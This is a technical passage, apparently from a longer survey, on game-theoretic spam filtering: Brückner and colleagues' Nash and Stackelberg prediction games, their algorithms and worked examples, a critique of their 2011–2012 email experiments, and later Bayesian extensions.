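Brückner and colleagues give two algorithms. One uses the Nikaido-Isoda function, which adds up how much each player could reduce its loss by changing its own move while the other player's move stays fixed. When each player makes its best possible change, this total is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the algorithm finds the equilibrium by minimizing it. In each round it computes both players' best responses to the current position and moves part of the way towards them, shortening the step until the total falls by enough. The partial step prevents the overshooting that comes from moving all the way to the best responses each time, as Dalvi and colleagues' players did. The method usually needs only a few rounds, but each round requires solving several optimization problems.

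The other algorithm, extragradient descent, uses only slopes to choose its steps. If both players step downhill at the same time, they can circle around the equilibrium, because each step changes the other player's slope. The extragradient method first takes a trial step for both players, measures the slopes there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. Each round takes little computation, but the method often needs several thousand rounds to converge. The experiments didn't show which of the two algorithms is faster.

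Size is a problem for both, because the adversary chooses a new version of every training message. With 400 messages and the 541,713 words of the largest mail collection in the paper, that would be over 200 million numbers. The experimenters therefore described each message by its position relative to the 400 training messages, which reduces the number to 160,000. This restricts the adversary to mixtures of the training messages, so it cannot, for instance, add a word that none of them contains.

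Brückner and colleagues also tested what happens when the bound on the regularization weights fails. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 400 emails from an email provider's collection and ran both algorithms from random starting points. The two always reached the same filter, to within machine precision, when the bound held and when the product of the weights was up to four times too small. At larger violations (factors of 8 and 16 according to the text, 16 and 64 according to the plot's legend), some runs didn't converge and others moved toward different equilibria. As they note, a second equilibrium may be hard to reach from a random start, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that an equilibrium is unique.

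## 2011: the Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer gave three reasons why a filter trained for Nash play can fail. The game may have several equilibria, and the provider can't tell which one the spammer will play. The spammer may not play its part of the equilibrium at all, in which case both players may do arbitrarily badly. The spammer may also have tested drafts against the filter, which violates the Nash game's assumption that both players choose at the same time.

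In the Stackelberg prediction game, published in 2011, the provider moves first by committing to a filter. The spammer sees the filter and then rewrites its mail. Real spammers seldom see a filter's weights, but the provider prepares for one who might have learned them.

The Stackelberg game deals with multiple equilibria and probing, but only partly with irrational spammers. The spammer no longer has to know the provider's costs or work out an equilibrium. It only has to find its best reply to an existing filter, which it can approach by trial and error. But the model still assumes that this reply minimizes the cost function the provider wrote down for the spammer. Brückner's thesis explicitly assumes that the provider knows both players' costs and all their possible moves. A spammer with different costs will send different mail from what the provider prepared for.

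### A problem inside a problem

The two cost functions are those of the Nash game. For a given filter $w$, the adversary's best replies form the set

$$R(w) = \arg\min_{x'}\; \theta_{+1}(w, x')$$

and the provider solves

$$\min_w\; \max_{x' \in R(w)}\; \theta_{-1}(w, x')$$

This is a bilevel problem because one of its constraints is an optimization problem. It resembles worst-case training, except that the maximum is taken only over the adversary's best replies. The maximum therefore matters only when the adversary has more than one best reply, in which case the provider assumes the adversary will choose the one that is worst for the provider.

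Game theorists more often assume the opposite, that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. In his thesis, Brückner uses that rule to define Stackelberg equilibria in general, but he uses the cautious rule for prediction games. The cautious rule seems better for email, since a spammer has no reason to help the provider.

A small example shows what the rule changes and why these problems are hard. It uses the one-message game from the last section, with logistic losses and $\rho_{+1} = 1$, but sets $\rho_{-1} = 0.1$ and makes the feature a word that is either present (1) or absent (0). The spammer's loss is $\log(1 + e^w)$ if it keeps the word and $\log 2 + \frac{1}{2} \approx 1.193$ if it deletes it. These are equal at $w \approx 0.832$, so the spammer keeps the word below that weight and deletes it above.

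As the provider raises the weight towards 0.832, its cost falls towards 0.396. Just above 0.832, the spammer drops the word and the provider's cost jumps to 0.728. At exactly 0.832, the spammer is indifferent. Under the favourable rule, the provider chooses this weight and its cost is 0.396. Under the cautious rule, its cost there would be 0.728, so it has to stay slightly below 0.832, and no weight is optimal because it can always do better by moving a little closer. A provider that ignores the spammer's response picks a weight of 1.63, so the spammer drops the word and the provider's cost is 0.83.

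With thousands of words, the adversary's reply can change abruptly in many places, and the provider has to solve the adversary's problem again for each filter it considers. Algorithms that follow the slope of the provider's cost don't work at these jumps, where the slope is undefined. *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming* (Ben-Ayed and Blair, 1988) proves that the problem is NP-hard even if every cost and constraint is linear, and gives small examples in which two published algorithms can miss the optimum. *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions* (2025) proves that when the follower has a fixed number of variables, the cautious version of the linear problem is one complexity class harder than the favourable one.

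The usual approach in 2011 was to replace the inner problem with the equations and inequalities its solution must satisfy, then relax some of them. Brückner and Scheffer objected that such methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum. They looked for a special case in which the inner problem almost disappears.

### One number per message

Their Theorem 1 depends on two features of the model: the filter's score is linear, and the transformation cost is a squared distance. Once $w$ is fixed, the adversary can treat each message separately. For message $i$ it minimizes

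$$c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_{+1}}{2n}\,\|x'_i - x_i\|^2$$

Any change to the message splits into a part along the weight vector and a part at right angles to it:

$$x'_i - x_i = \tau_i w + u_i, \qquad w \cdot u_i = 0$$

The new score, $w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2$, doesn't depend on $u_i$, but the squared distance, $\tau_i^2\|w\|^2 + \|u_i\|^2$, grows with $\|u_i\|$. Changes at right angles to $w$ therefore increase the adversary's distance penalty without changing the score, so its best reply has $u_i = 0$. If "mortgage" has a weight of 2 and "seminar" a weight of −1, the smallest rewrite that achieves a given change in score removes two units of "mortgage" for every unit of "seminar" that it adds.

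All that remains for the adversary to choose is the number $\tau_i$, which says how far to move the message along $w$. Its cost is now

$$c_{+1,i}\,\ell_{+1}(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_{+1}}{2n}\,\tau_i^2\,\|w\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau_i$ to zero and dividing by $\|w\|^2$ gives

$$\tau_i = -\frac{n}{\rho_{+1}}\,c_{+1,i}\;\ell'_{+1}(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i)$$

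where $\ell'_{+1}$ is the slope of the adversary's loss. The unknown $\tau_i$ appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution. The left side rises with $\tau_i$, and the right side never rises, because the slope of a convex function never falls.

The provider can now put these replies into its own cost:

$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2,\, y_i) + \frac{\rho_{-1}}{2}\|w\|^2$$

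subject to the equation for $\tau_i$ for every message. According to Theorem 1, any solution of this problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the adversary turns $x_i$ into $x_i + \tau_i w$. The inner optimization problem has become $n$ equations. With 400 training messages, the adversary's part shrinks from the 160,000 numbers of the Nash algorithms to 400 values of $\tau$.

The reduced problem also works with kernels, functions that measure how similar two messages are without listing their features. The provider writes $w$ as a weighted sum of the training messages, so every term depends only on similarities between pairs of training messages. The provider can't reconstruct the rewritten messages from these similarities alone, but it doesn't need those messages to run the filter.

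### What the theorem needs, and words that break it

The Stackelberg game requires the adversary's loss to be convex and have a continuous slope, but the learner's loss doesn't have to be convex. The game also doesn't require the two losses to have equal curvature or the regularization weights to exceed a bound, as the uniqueness theorem for the Nash game did.

The demanding condition is that every point in the feature space must correspond to some possible message, because the derivation lets the adversary move a message to any point along $w$. Yes-or-no word features violate this condition because they allow only a finite number of messages, which can't fill a continuous space. Brückner and Scheffer's own spam filters used such features, and describing each message by its position relative to the training messages doesn't remove the problem. Their filters are therefore exact solutions of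 a different game, in which the spammer may add a fraction of a word or remove more of a word than the message contains. The Nash game could rule out such removals by bounding the sets of moves. Brückner's thesis accordingly calls the reduced problem a relaxed version of the bilevel program.

In the example with one word, the relaxed spammer would cut the feature to about 0.59, and the provider's best weight against it is about 0.68. A real spammer keeps the word, because that weight is below 0.832. The provider's cost is then 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.396 it could have approached and much better than the 0.83 it gets by ignoring the spammer. The relaxed filter's weight is therefore a little too low here, but the theorem doesn't establish how the filter compares when a spammer chooses among thousands of whole words.

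The relaxation also makes the tie rule unnecessary. A convex loss plus a squared distance has a single minimum, so the adversary has only one best reply in feature space. Several messages may correspond to that point, but the filter gives them all the same score, so it makes no difference to the provider which one the spammer sends. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) instead keeps the data in its original space, where an adversary can have several distinct best replies.

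### Why several Nash equilibria do no harm

Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper still cites the 2009 theorem on unique Nash equilibria, whose proof Kanzow had found to be wrong in 2010. The filter-first game doesn't depend on that theorem. If the adversary has only one best reply to each filter, a provider that moves first can do at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its filter from that equilibrium and the adversary will then play its part. If several Stackelberg equilibria exist, they are all equally good for the provider, so it can choose any of them.

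In the last section's game with three equilibria, a provider that guessed the wrong equilibrium could end up with a cost of 0.61 instead of 0.005. If the provider moves first, its best weight is about 8.3, and its cost is about 1% lower than at the better equilibrium. Neither side has to guess, because the spammer sees the filter before replying.

Finding the best filter is still difficult, because the reduced problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer recommend sequential quadratic programming, a standard method that repeatedly approximates the problem by one with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, then moves to its solution. Their Proposition 1 shows that if the learner's loss has two continuous derivatives and the adversary's has three, the method can find a point that satisfies the first-order conditions. Roughly, this means that the objective doesn't improve at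 a nonzero initial rate in any direction the constraints allow. Every smooth local minimum with well-behaved constraints satisfies these conditions, but so do some points that aren't minima. Brückner and Scheffer describe the result as locally optimal, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose the training set is one legitimate message whose only feature is 0, the adversary's loss is the score itself, $\rho_{+1} = 1$ and $\rho_{-1} = 0.5$. The adversary's reply to a weight $w$ is to move the feature to $-w$, so the score becomes $-w^2$. With the logistic loss, the provider's cost is

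$$\log(1 + e^{-w^2}) + \tfrac{1}{4}w^2$$

The slope is zero at $w = 0$, so a solver that follows the slope will stay there if it starts there. Yet the cost there is 0.693, higher than at any nearby weight. The minima are at $w \approx \pm 1.05$, where the cost is 0.562. The provider does better with a larger weight because this honest sender rewrites its mail to help the filter, and rewrites it more as the weight grows.

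For squared-error losses, *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) recast the game as a single convex program, and *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) recast it as a least-squares problem on a sphere.

### Worst-case loss

Brückner and Scheffer worked out the game for three choices of the adversary's loss. In the first, the adversary's loss is the negative of the learner's, $\ell_{+1} = -\ell_{-1}$, and both players give each message the same weight. Such a loss isn't convex unless it is a straight line, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. But the problem still separates by message, and the adversary solves

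$$\max_{x'_i}\; c_{-1,i}\,\ell_{-1}(w \cdot x'_i,\, y_i) - \frac{\rho_{+1}}{2n}\|x'_i - x_i\|^2$$

Brückner and Scheffer replace the penalty on distance with a limit, so the adversary does as much damage as it can within a ball around the original message. The game then becomes worst-case training in which each message's perturbation set is a ball. With the hinge loss, it is a version of the support vector machine for invariances that Teo, Globerson and colleagues had proposed in 2007 in *Convex Learning with Invariances*.

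An invariance, in their sense, is a change to an input that shouldn't change its label, such as rewriting "Viagra" as "V1agra". They note that only small changes preserve the label, since one substitution and one insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". Training on the worst permitted change keeps the problem convex, because the maximum of convex functions is convex. In their spam test, the adversary could multiply the counts of up to $K$ words by factors between a lower and an upper limit, such as 0.5 and 1.5. Setting the limits to 0 and 1 gives Globerson and Roweis's deletion model.

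For a fixed filter, each penalty on the size of the adversary's changes is equivalent to some limit on their size, but that limit changes with the filter's weights. With the hinge loss, when a penalized adversary alters a spam message, it moves the message along $w$ by a distance proportional to $\|w\|$, which lowers the score in proportion to $\|w\|^2$. An adversary with a fixed limit lowers the score in proportion to $\|w\|$. Doubling all the weights therefore quadruples the first reduction and doubles the second. The two training problems are different because only the penalized adversary makes larger changes when the weights are larger.

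The tie rule matters again in the version that penalizes the spammer for changing a message. Suppose a full move lowers a spam message's score by 1, and the message starts at 1.5. The provider's hinge loss is zero if the spammer leaves the message alone and 0.5 if the spammer moves it to 0.5. The penalty for moving it exactly equals what the spammer gains from the provider's loss, so the spammer is indifferent between the two. A cautious provider assumes the spammer will move the message and counts the loss.

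### Linear loss

The second adversary has the loss $\ell_{+1}(z, y) = z$, so it wants every message to score as low as possible, whether spam or legitimate. The slope is always 1, and the equation for $\tau_i$ becomes

$$\tau_i = -\frac{n}{\rho_{+1}}\,c_{+1,i}$$

If all messages have the weight $c_{+1,i} = 1/n$, every score falls by the same amount, $\kappa = \|w\|^2/\rho_{+1}$.

An ordinary support vector machine is trained to give every spam a score of at least 1 and every legitimate message a score of at most −1. Since the adversary will lower all scores by $\kappa$, the provider has to aim for scores of at least $1 + \kappa$ on spam and at most $-1 + \kappa$ on legitimate mail. With $\rho_{+1} = 4$ and $\|w\|^2 = 2$, $\kappa$ is 0.5, so spam needs a margin of 1.5 and legitimate mail a margin of 0.5. As the penalty for rewriting grows, $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero and these targets approach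 those of the ordinary support vector machine.

These constraints have the same form as those of a method with no adversary. In *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation*, Li and Shawe-Taylor wanted to find documents on rare topics. They had only a few positive examples to learn from, so they thought it safer to keep the boundary further from those examples. They also proved that when the filter has an intercept, a constant added to every score, uneven margins only shift the threshold of an ordinary support vector machine and rescale its weights.

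Brückner and Scheffer's filter has no intercept, so the adversary changes the filter's weights. With an unpenalized intercept, the linear-loss game would be almost trivial, because the provider could train as if there were no spammer, work out $\kappa$ and lower its threshold by that amount.

Brückner and Scheffer find the wider margin for spam intuitive, because spam varies a lot and legitimate mail hardly changes. But in this version of the game, honest senders rewrite their messages exactly as much as spammers do. A linear loss also gives the spammer as much benefit from lowering a score from 10 to 9, which still marks the message as spam, as from getting a message past the threshold.

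### Logistic loss

The third adversary has the loss $\log(1 + e^z)$, the same as in Nash logistic regression. Like the linear loss, it meets the conditions that Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 set for the adversary's loss. Its slope at a score $z$ is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, which is also the spam probability that logistic regression assigns to that score. The equation becomes

$$\tau_i = -\frac{n}{\rho_{+1}}\cdot\frac{c_{+1,i}}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i\|w\|^2)}}$$

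The sender moves a message further when the filter assigns it a higher probability of being spam after the move. If an adversary with linear loss would lower every score by 1, one with logistic loss lowers a score of 5 by 0.98, a score of 0 by 0.40 and a score of −3 by only 0.05. Legitimate mail with a very low score therefore stays almost unchanged, although the model allows its senders to rewrite it. Obvious spam still changes a lot, even when it stays well above the threshold.

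### The one-message game with the filter first

The one-message game from the last section, with $x = 1$, both regularization weights equal to 1 and logistic losses, has a filter-first solution that readers can check by hand. The equation for $\tau$ gives $\tau = -1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score after the rewrite. Writing $p$ for $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, the score satisfies

$$s = w - p\,w^2$$

and the provider minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-s}) + \frac{1}{2}w^2$. Differentiating both expressions with respect to $w$ gives the condition

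$$w = (1 - p)\,\frac{ds}{dw}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dw} = \frac{1 - 2wp}{1 + w^2 p(1 - p)}$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.290$. At this weight the score is 0.243 and $p$ is 0.560, so the slope is $0.674/1.021 \approx 0.661$. Then $0.440 \times 0.661 \approx 0.290$, as required. The spammer moves the feature to $1 - 0.560 \times 0.290 \approx 0.837$.

A provider that treated the message as fixed at 0.837 would expect each extra unit of weight to add 0.837 to the score. The provider that moves first knows that the spammer will respond by toning the message down further, so it expects each extra unit to add only 0.661 and chooses a smaller weight. The table compares the three ways of choosing the filter, with the spammer's best reply to each.

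| How the provider chooses | Filter weight | Feature after rewriting | Provider's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the spammer | 0.401 | 0.769 | 0.631 | 0.886 |
| Plays the Nash equilibrium | 0.346 | 0.803 | 0.624 | 0.861 |
| Moves first | 0.290 | 0.837 | 0.621 | 0.835 |

Moving first saves the provider about 0.003 compared with the Nash equilibrium, less than half of what it saved by taking the spammer into account. The spammer gains even more, which could not happen in a zero-sum game.

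The provider's total loss falls because the penalty on the weight shrinks, from 0.080 when the provider ignores the spammer to 0.060 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.042 when it moves first. The loss on the message itself rises by less, from 0.551 to 0.564 and then 0.579, because the altered message gets a lower spam score each time. Whether the provider is better off depends on whether the penalty measures something it cares about. Brückner and Scheffer include the penalty because the rewritten training messages are only a stand-in for future mail, and a filter with large weights may fit them too closely.

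The provider also has to keep its commitment, as in the game with two filters. Once the spammer has moved the feature to 0.837, the provider could lower its cost to 0.619 by retraining and raising the weight to 0.357. A spammer who expects this will prepare for the retrained filter instead of the announced one. If both sides reason this way, they return to the Nash equilibrium, where the provider's cost is 0.624.

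## 2011 and 2012: what the spam experiments showed

In the one-message game, committing first reduced the provider's loss by only about 0.003 compared with the Nash equilibrium. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer compared the different games on real mail by training seven filters on old messages and measuring how well each one sorted mail that arrived up to several years later. In 2012 Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer ran a similar comparison for their two Nash filters and added a test in which a simulated spammer rewrote the mail.

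### Old mail for training, later mail for testing

Both papers use the same four collections.

| Collection | Emails | Distinct words | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

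The mailing-list collection combines messages from public lists about information technology with spam from a trap, a set of addresses kept only to attract it. As in Ling-Spam, the spam and legitimate mail come from different places, so a filter can score well partly by recognizing the source. The private collection holds newsletters and the experimenters' own mail. The last collection comes from a spam-filtering contest, and *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes it as every message delivered to one server over three months. According to Brückner, spam makes up 65% to 77% of each collection.

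For the 2011 comparison, Brückner and Scheffer trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest emails in each collection, and repeated the draw 20 times. They chose each filter's regularization weights by five-fold cross-validation on those 400 messages. They then sorted the newer emails by date, split them into 20 blocks and scored every filter on every block.

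The score was the F-measure, which combines two proportions. Precision $P$ is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall $R$ is the share of spam that the filter blocks. The F-measure is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of spam messages blocked, $FP$ the number of legitimate messages blocked and $FN$ the number of spam messages delivered. The second form shows that both kinds of error count equally.

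That is a poor match for email. If 700 of 1,000 messages are spam, a filter that catches 630 of them and blocks nothing legitimate scores 0.947. One that catches 680 but also blocks 50 of the 300 legitimate messages scores 0.951, although most users would find it unusable. A filter that blocked every message would score between 0.79 and 0.87, given the shares of spam in these collections. NIST, the US standards institute, ran the contest that produced the fourth collection. The contest also presented mail in date order, but NIST's *Overview* of it describes analyzing the filters' scores with ROC curves, which plot spam caught against legitimate mail lost at every possible threshold. Neither Brückner paper reports precision and recall separately.

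Some of the game filters' gains may come simply from blocking more mail. Training against an adversary who lowers scores gives spam the wider margin, which may lead the filter to block more. This raises the F-measure when spam outnumbers legitimate mail and an ageing filter's main fault is letting new spam through. An ordinary filter with a lower threshold might have recovered part of the difference.

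### Seven filters in 2011

The seven filters were an ordinary support vector machine, ordinary logistic regression, Nash logistic regression, three Stackelberg filters (with worst-case, linear and logistic loss for the adversary) and the support vector machine for invariances, which is trained against the most damaging rescaling of word features. For each block of mail and each pair of filters, Brückner and Scheffer ran a paired t-test on the 20 pairs of scores and counted a win when the difference was significant at the 5% level. Four collections with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons per pair. For each filter, the totals in the second column below are sums over the other six filters.

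| Filter | Wins : losses, all opponents | Against logistic Stackelberg | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 288 : 41 | 14 : 16 | – |
| Logistic Stackelberg | 243 : 62 | – | 16 : 14 |
| Linear Stackelberg | 198 : 105 | 10 : 23 | 17 : 33 |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 188 : 108 | 18 : 30 | 6 : 40 |
| Worst-case Stackelberg | 117 : 198 | 9 : 48 | 2 : 57 |
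| Logistic regression | 58 : 253 | 5 : 57 | 0 : 72 |
| Support vector machine | 28 : 353 | 6 : 69 | 0 : 72 |

Judged by the whole table of comparisons, Nash logistic regression came first. It did better than the logistic Stackelberg filter against each of the five opponents they had in common. Brückner and Scheffer emphasize that the Stackelberg filter has more wins than losses against every other method, including 69 to 6 against the plain support vector machine. Against Nash logistic regression, though, it won 16 and lost 14, with no significant difference in the other 50 comparisons.

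The table counts a win the same whether the gap is 0.002 or 0.1, so it doesn't show how much more spam the better filter would have stopped. The t-tests account only for random variation in the choice of the 400 training messages. Neighbouring blocks contain similar mail and were used to test the same 20 trained versions of each filter, so the 80 comparisons amount to only four independent ones, one per collection. The collections also differed in some details, with the linear Stackelberg filter slightly ahead of the logistic one on the provider's mail and behind it on the mailing lists.

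On the TREC mail, most of the filters performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer believe that the three months it covers were too short for spam to change much, so training and test mail had nearly the same distribution and a method built for change had little to offer. The other three collections span three to seven years, and on those the game filters did better than the rest. This is the best evidence in either paper that the gains are related to change over time, although the collections may differ in more than the period they cover.

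### Baselines that changed places

The 2012 comparison used the same collections and the same kind of test. Both Nash filters again beat the ordinary ones. Nash logistic regression won 57 to 8 against the support vector machine and 59 to 5 against logistic regression. The Nash support vector machine beat the same two filters 65 to 2 and 71 to 2, and it beat Nash logistic regression 30 to 22.

Among the ordinary filters, however, logistic regression beat the support vector machine 44 to 6 in 2011 but lost to it 2 to 40 in 2012. Neither paper explains the reversal. The 2012 paper also ranks the support vector machine for invariances above the plain one, although the plain one wins 30 to 20 in the paper's own table.

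Brückner's thesis, from the same year, compares the Stackelberg filters with the new baselines. The counts among the three Stackelberg filters are identical to those of 2011, but the logistic filter's record against the support vector machine for invariances improved from 30–18 to 56–1. The support vector machine's imagined adversary rescaled words in 2011 but deleted them in the thesis. The margin by which a game with costs beats worst-case training therefore depends heavily on the choice of worst case. The thesis table omits the rescaling version, which came closer in 2011. It also omits Nash logistic regression, so the 16–14 result was never rerun against the revised set-up.

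The broad finding still holds, since the better game filters outlasted the ordinary ones in all three texts. But it seems a difference such as 30 to 18 could easily come from tuning.

### How costly is rewriting for the spammer?

The adversary's penalty for rewriting, $\rho_{+1}$, is the number in the model that a provider is least able to look up. Brückner and colleagues tried to learn it from mail. They trained on the 2,000 oldest emails, tuned on the next 2,000, and hoped that spam had changed enough between the two groups to show how fast spammers adapt.

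$\rho_{+1}$ barely affected the F-measure on the tuning mail but affected it considerably on the much later test mail. They concluded that $\rho_{+1}$ is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or some outside knowledge of the spammer. For the remaining experiments they fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, the values that generally did best on the tuning mail. They also let the worst-case adversary delete up to 25 words per spam. The provider's own weight $\rho_{-1}$ was easier to estimate, and the estimates came close to the best values on all four collections.

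This is a problem for the 2011 results too. Cross-validation within 400 messages from one period gives even less information about future spammers than the 2012 tuning mail did. Brückner and Scheffer don't report which values of $\rho_{+1}$ cross-validation selected. The adversary may have helped as a kind of extra regularizer, whether or not it resembled a spammer.

### A simulated spammer

In one experiment in the 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues simulated a spammer who plays a Nash equilibrium, because they could not be certain that real spammers do. The provider trained a filter on 400 old messages. The simulated spammer took a different 400 from the same period and rewrote them according to the equilibrium. The researchers then tested an ordinary filter and a Nash filter on both the unmodified and the rewritten messages, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

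These are the F-measures for logistic regression and its Nash version. The last column, calculated from the other four, gives the probability of rewriting above which the Nash filter has the higher average score.

| Collection | Untouched: ordinary | Untouched: Nash | Rewritten: ordinary | Rewritten: Nash | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 | about 72% |
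| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 | about 14% |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 | about 65% |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 | about 14% |

As expected, the Nash filter performs best whenever the spammer behaves as the game assumes. When there is no such spammer, its loss on the provider's mail is noticeable, at 0.033, compared with a gain of 0.013 when there is one. For the Nash support vector machine, the loss is 0.016 and the gain is 0.011.

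The simulated spammer also has the costs that the filter assumes, as in the 2004 tests. Even against ordinary logistic regression, it makes the changes that would suit a contest with a Nash filter. A spammer who had probed the ordinary filter would target its weak points and presumably do more damage. The finished Nash filter was also never tested against a spammer who could reply to it. The 2011 theorem had reduced the adversary's best reply to one equation per message, so testing the Stackelberg filters with a fresh reply to each filter would have needed little computation, but the 2011 paper has no such test.

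### How many words the spammer changed

The models also let honest senders rewrite their mail. Few real senders do this to get past a filter, though newsletter senders might, so both papers check whether the honest senders in the models leave their messages alone, and they mostly do. The average changes per message for the logistic Stackelberg filter were as follows.

| $\rho_{+1}$ | Spam: words added | Spam: words removed | Legitimate: added | Legitimate: removed |
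|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Legitimate mail scores low, and an adversary with logistic loss barely moves low-scoring messages.

The numbers were larger in the Nash games. On the provider's mail, the adversary of Nash logistic regression added 22.5 words to the average spam and removed 31.2, against 0.7 and 1.0 for legitimate mail. The worst-case adversary, which may only delete, used 24.8 of its 25 deletions. By this count, the supposedly pessimistic worst-case model had the milder spammer on this collection. On the mailing lists, the worst-case adversary changed more words, with 23.9 deletions against 8.6 additions and 10.9 removals in the Nash game. Brückner attributes the variation between collections to the provider's regularization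 weight, which he tuned separately for each.

Because the model allows fractions of a word, "14.6 words added" could mean 146 words added by a tenth each. The 2012 paper also plots the number of changes against $\rho_{+1}$ between 1 and 100, with $\rho_{-1}$ held at 1/400. The product of the two never exceeds 0.25, but the uniqueness theorem requires at least 1, so the plotted changes come from games that may have other equilibria. Neither paper compares the predicted changes with how spammers changed their messages over the following years, although the later mail was available.

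### More data, less advantage

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on between 50 and 3,200 emails from the provider's collection. The game filters, apart from the worst-case one, were significantly better than the ordinary filters, but as the training set grew, their advantage shrank and the gap in running time widened. The linear Stackelberg filter was the fastest of the game filters. In the 2012 experiments, the line-search algorithm took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter, and the extragradient method was also slow. Brückner and colleagues concluded that the benefit is greatest for small and medium-sized samples.

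According to the German Research Foundation's project page for the follow-up work, which ran to 2019, filters from the games stay accurate for longer, but the methods are "not immediately practical for large data sets". That is a problem for a large email provider, which has many messages, though it may not have enough correctly labelled ones.

### Mail that could not answer back

The later mail in the four collections was real, and some of it had surely changed in response to the filters that providers were running at the time. But no spammer had encountered any of the seven filters of 2011, so none of the test mail was written to evade them. The main result is therefore that a filter trained on 400 old messages loses accuracy more slowly if it was trained against a modelled adversary. The date-ordered tests do not show how well such a filter would work once spammers had learned to get round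 it.

The experiments can't settle the order of moves either. Moving first helps a filter by changing what the spammer sends, as with the lenient filter in the two-filter game. Recorded mail is the same for every filter, so this benefit can't appear in tests on it, and a filter that gave something up to gain the benefit would score worse. The near tie between the Nash and Stackelberg filters is about what one would expect from such a test, whichever model describes spammers better.

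Another experiment in Brückner's thesis is weak evidence that much of the change in these collections was ordinary drift rather than evasion. It tested a provider that moves last, sees the new mail without labels, and gives more weight to old messages that resemble it. Except on the mailing lists, this was not significantly better than weighting all old messages equally. Brückner suggests that the old spam might advertise watches and the new spam drugs. Reweighting the old messages would not help with such a change of product, which is not in itself an evasion.

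The design had a practical reason. Brückner had been put off the repeated game partly by the need for a real spammer to play against. The same need complicates a live test of a one-shot filter, because someone has to deploy the filter on enough mailboxes for spammers to care. Date-ordered mail was an improvement on the 2004 experiments, which mixed old and new messages.

He was better placed than most to try a deployment, because the German hosting company STRATO paid for his doctorate through a joint project on spam filtering. He thanks its developers for their patience while he implemented his algorithms. The closest thing to a record of the outcome is a press text by STRATO's chief technology officer, *Phishing, Pharming und Phraud* (Wienholtz, 2015), which says that the company's filter needs retraining only at fairly long intervals because it already uses approaches from game theory.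 Wienholtz names no algorithm and gives no figures, so it is impossible to tell whether STRATO was running a Nash filter, a Stackelberg filter or something looser, or how much it contributed. The filter also had modules that used the history of contact between two addresses, near-identical images, batches of similar messages and the reputation of the sending server.

Wienholtz's priorities differ from those reflected in the F-measure. Like Brightmail, he worries about users who have to search a junk folder for lost mail. He also describes how real spammers responded to a STRATO module that opened links that turned up suspiciously often and checked where they led. The spammers blacklisted the server that did the checking, so STRATO moved it to changing network addresses to make it look like any other visitor.

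## 2013 to 2026: relaxing the assumptions

The adversary in the prediction games can only rewrite messages, so it cannot blacklist a server as the spammers did to STRATO's. The games also assume that the provider knows the spammer's costs, runs a single fixed filter and faces one kind of adversary, who can add or remove fractions of a word. After 2012, several groups dropped one or more of these assumptions but kept an adversary with its own payoffs. Others looked for faster ways to solve the Stackelberg game under the same assumptions.

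### Costs the provider has to guess

Brückner and colleagues found that old mail provides little information about the cost of rewriting for spammers. A provider can treat that cost as uncertain by using a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information, such as its own costs, and the others know only a probability distribution over it. In 2013 Großhans and co-workers recast adversarial regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class, as a Bayesian game. Naveiro and colleagues knew of no other work that had relaxed the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs.

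Their own method, adversarial risk analysis, doesn't look for an equilibrium. It advises only the provider, who treats the spammer's move as random. When message $x'$ arrives, the provider calculates how likely it is among spam:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x} q(x \to x')\, P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $q(x \to x')$ is the provider's probability that the spammer would turn $x$ into $x'$. In the 2004 filter, every $q$ was 0 or 1.

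The provider estimates $q$ by simulation. For each draw, it picks random values for the spammer's gain from delivery, its losses from a blocked message and from each changed word, its risk tolerance, and its estimate of the chance of being blocked. It then computes the spammer's best move given those values. After 1,000 draws, $q(x \to x')$ is the share in which the spammer turned $x$ into $x'$.

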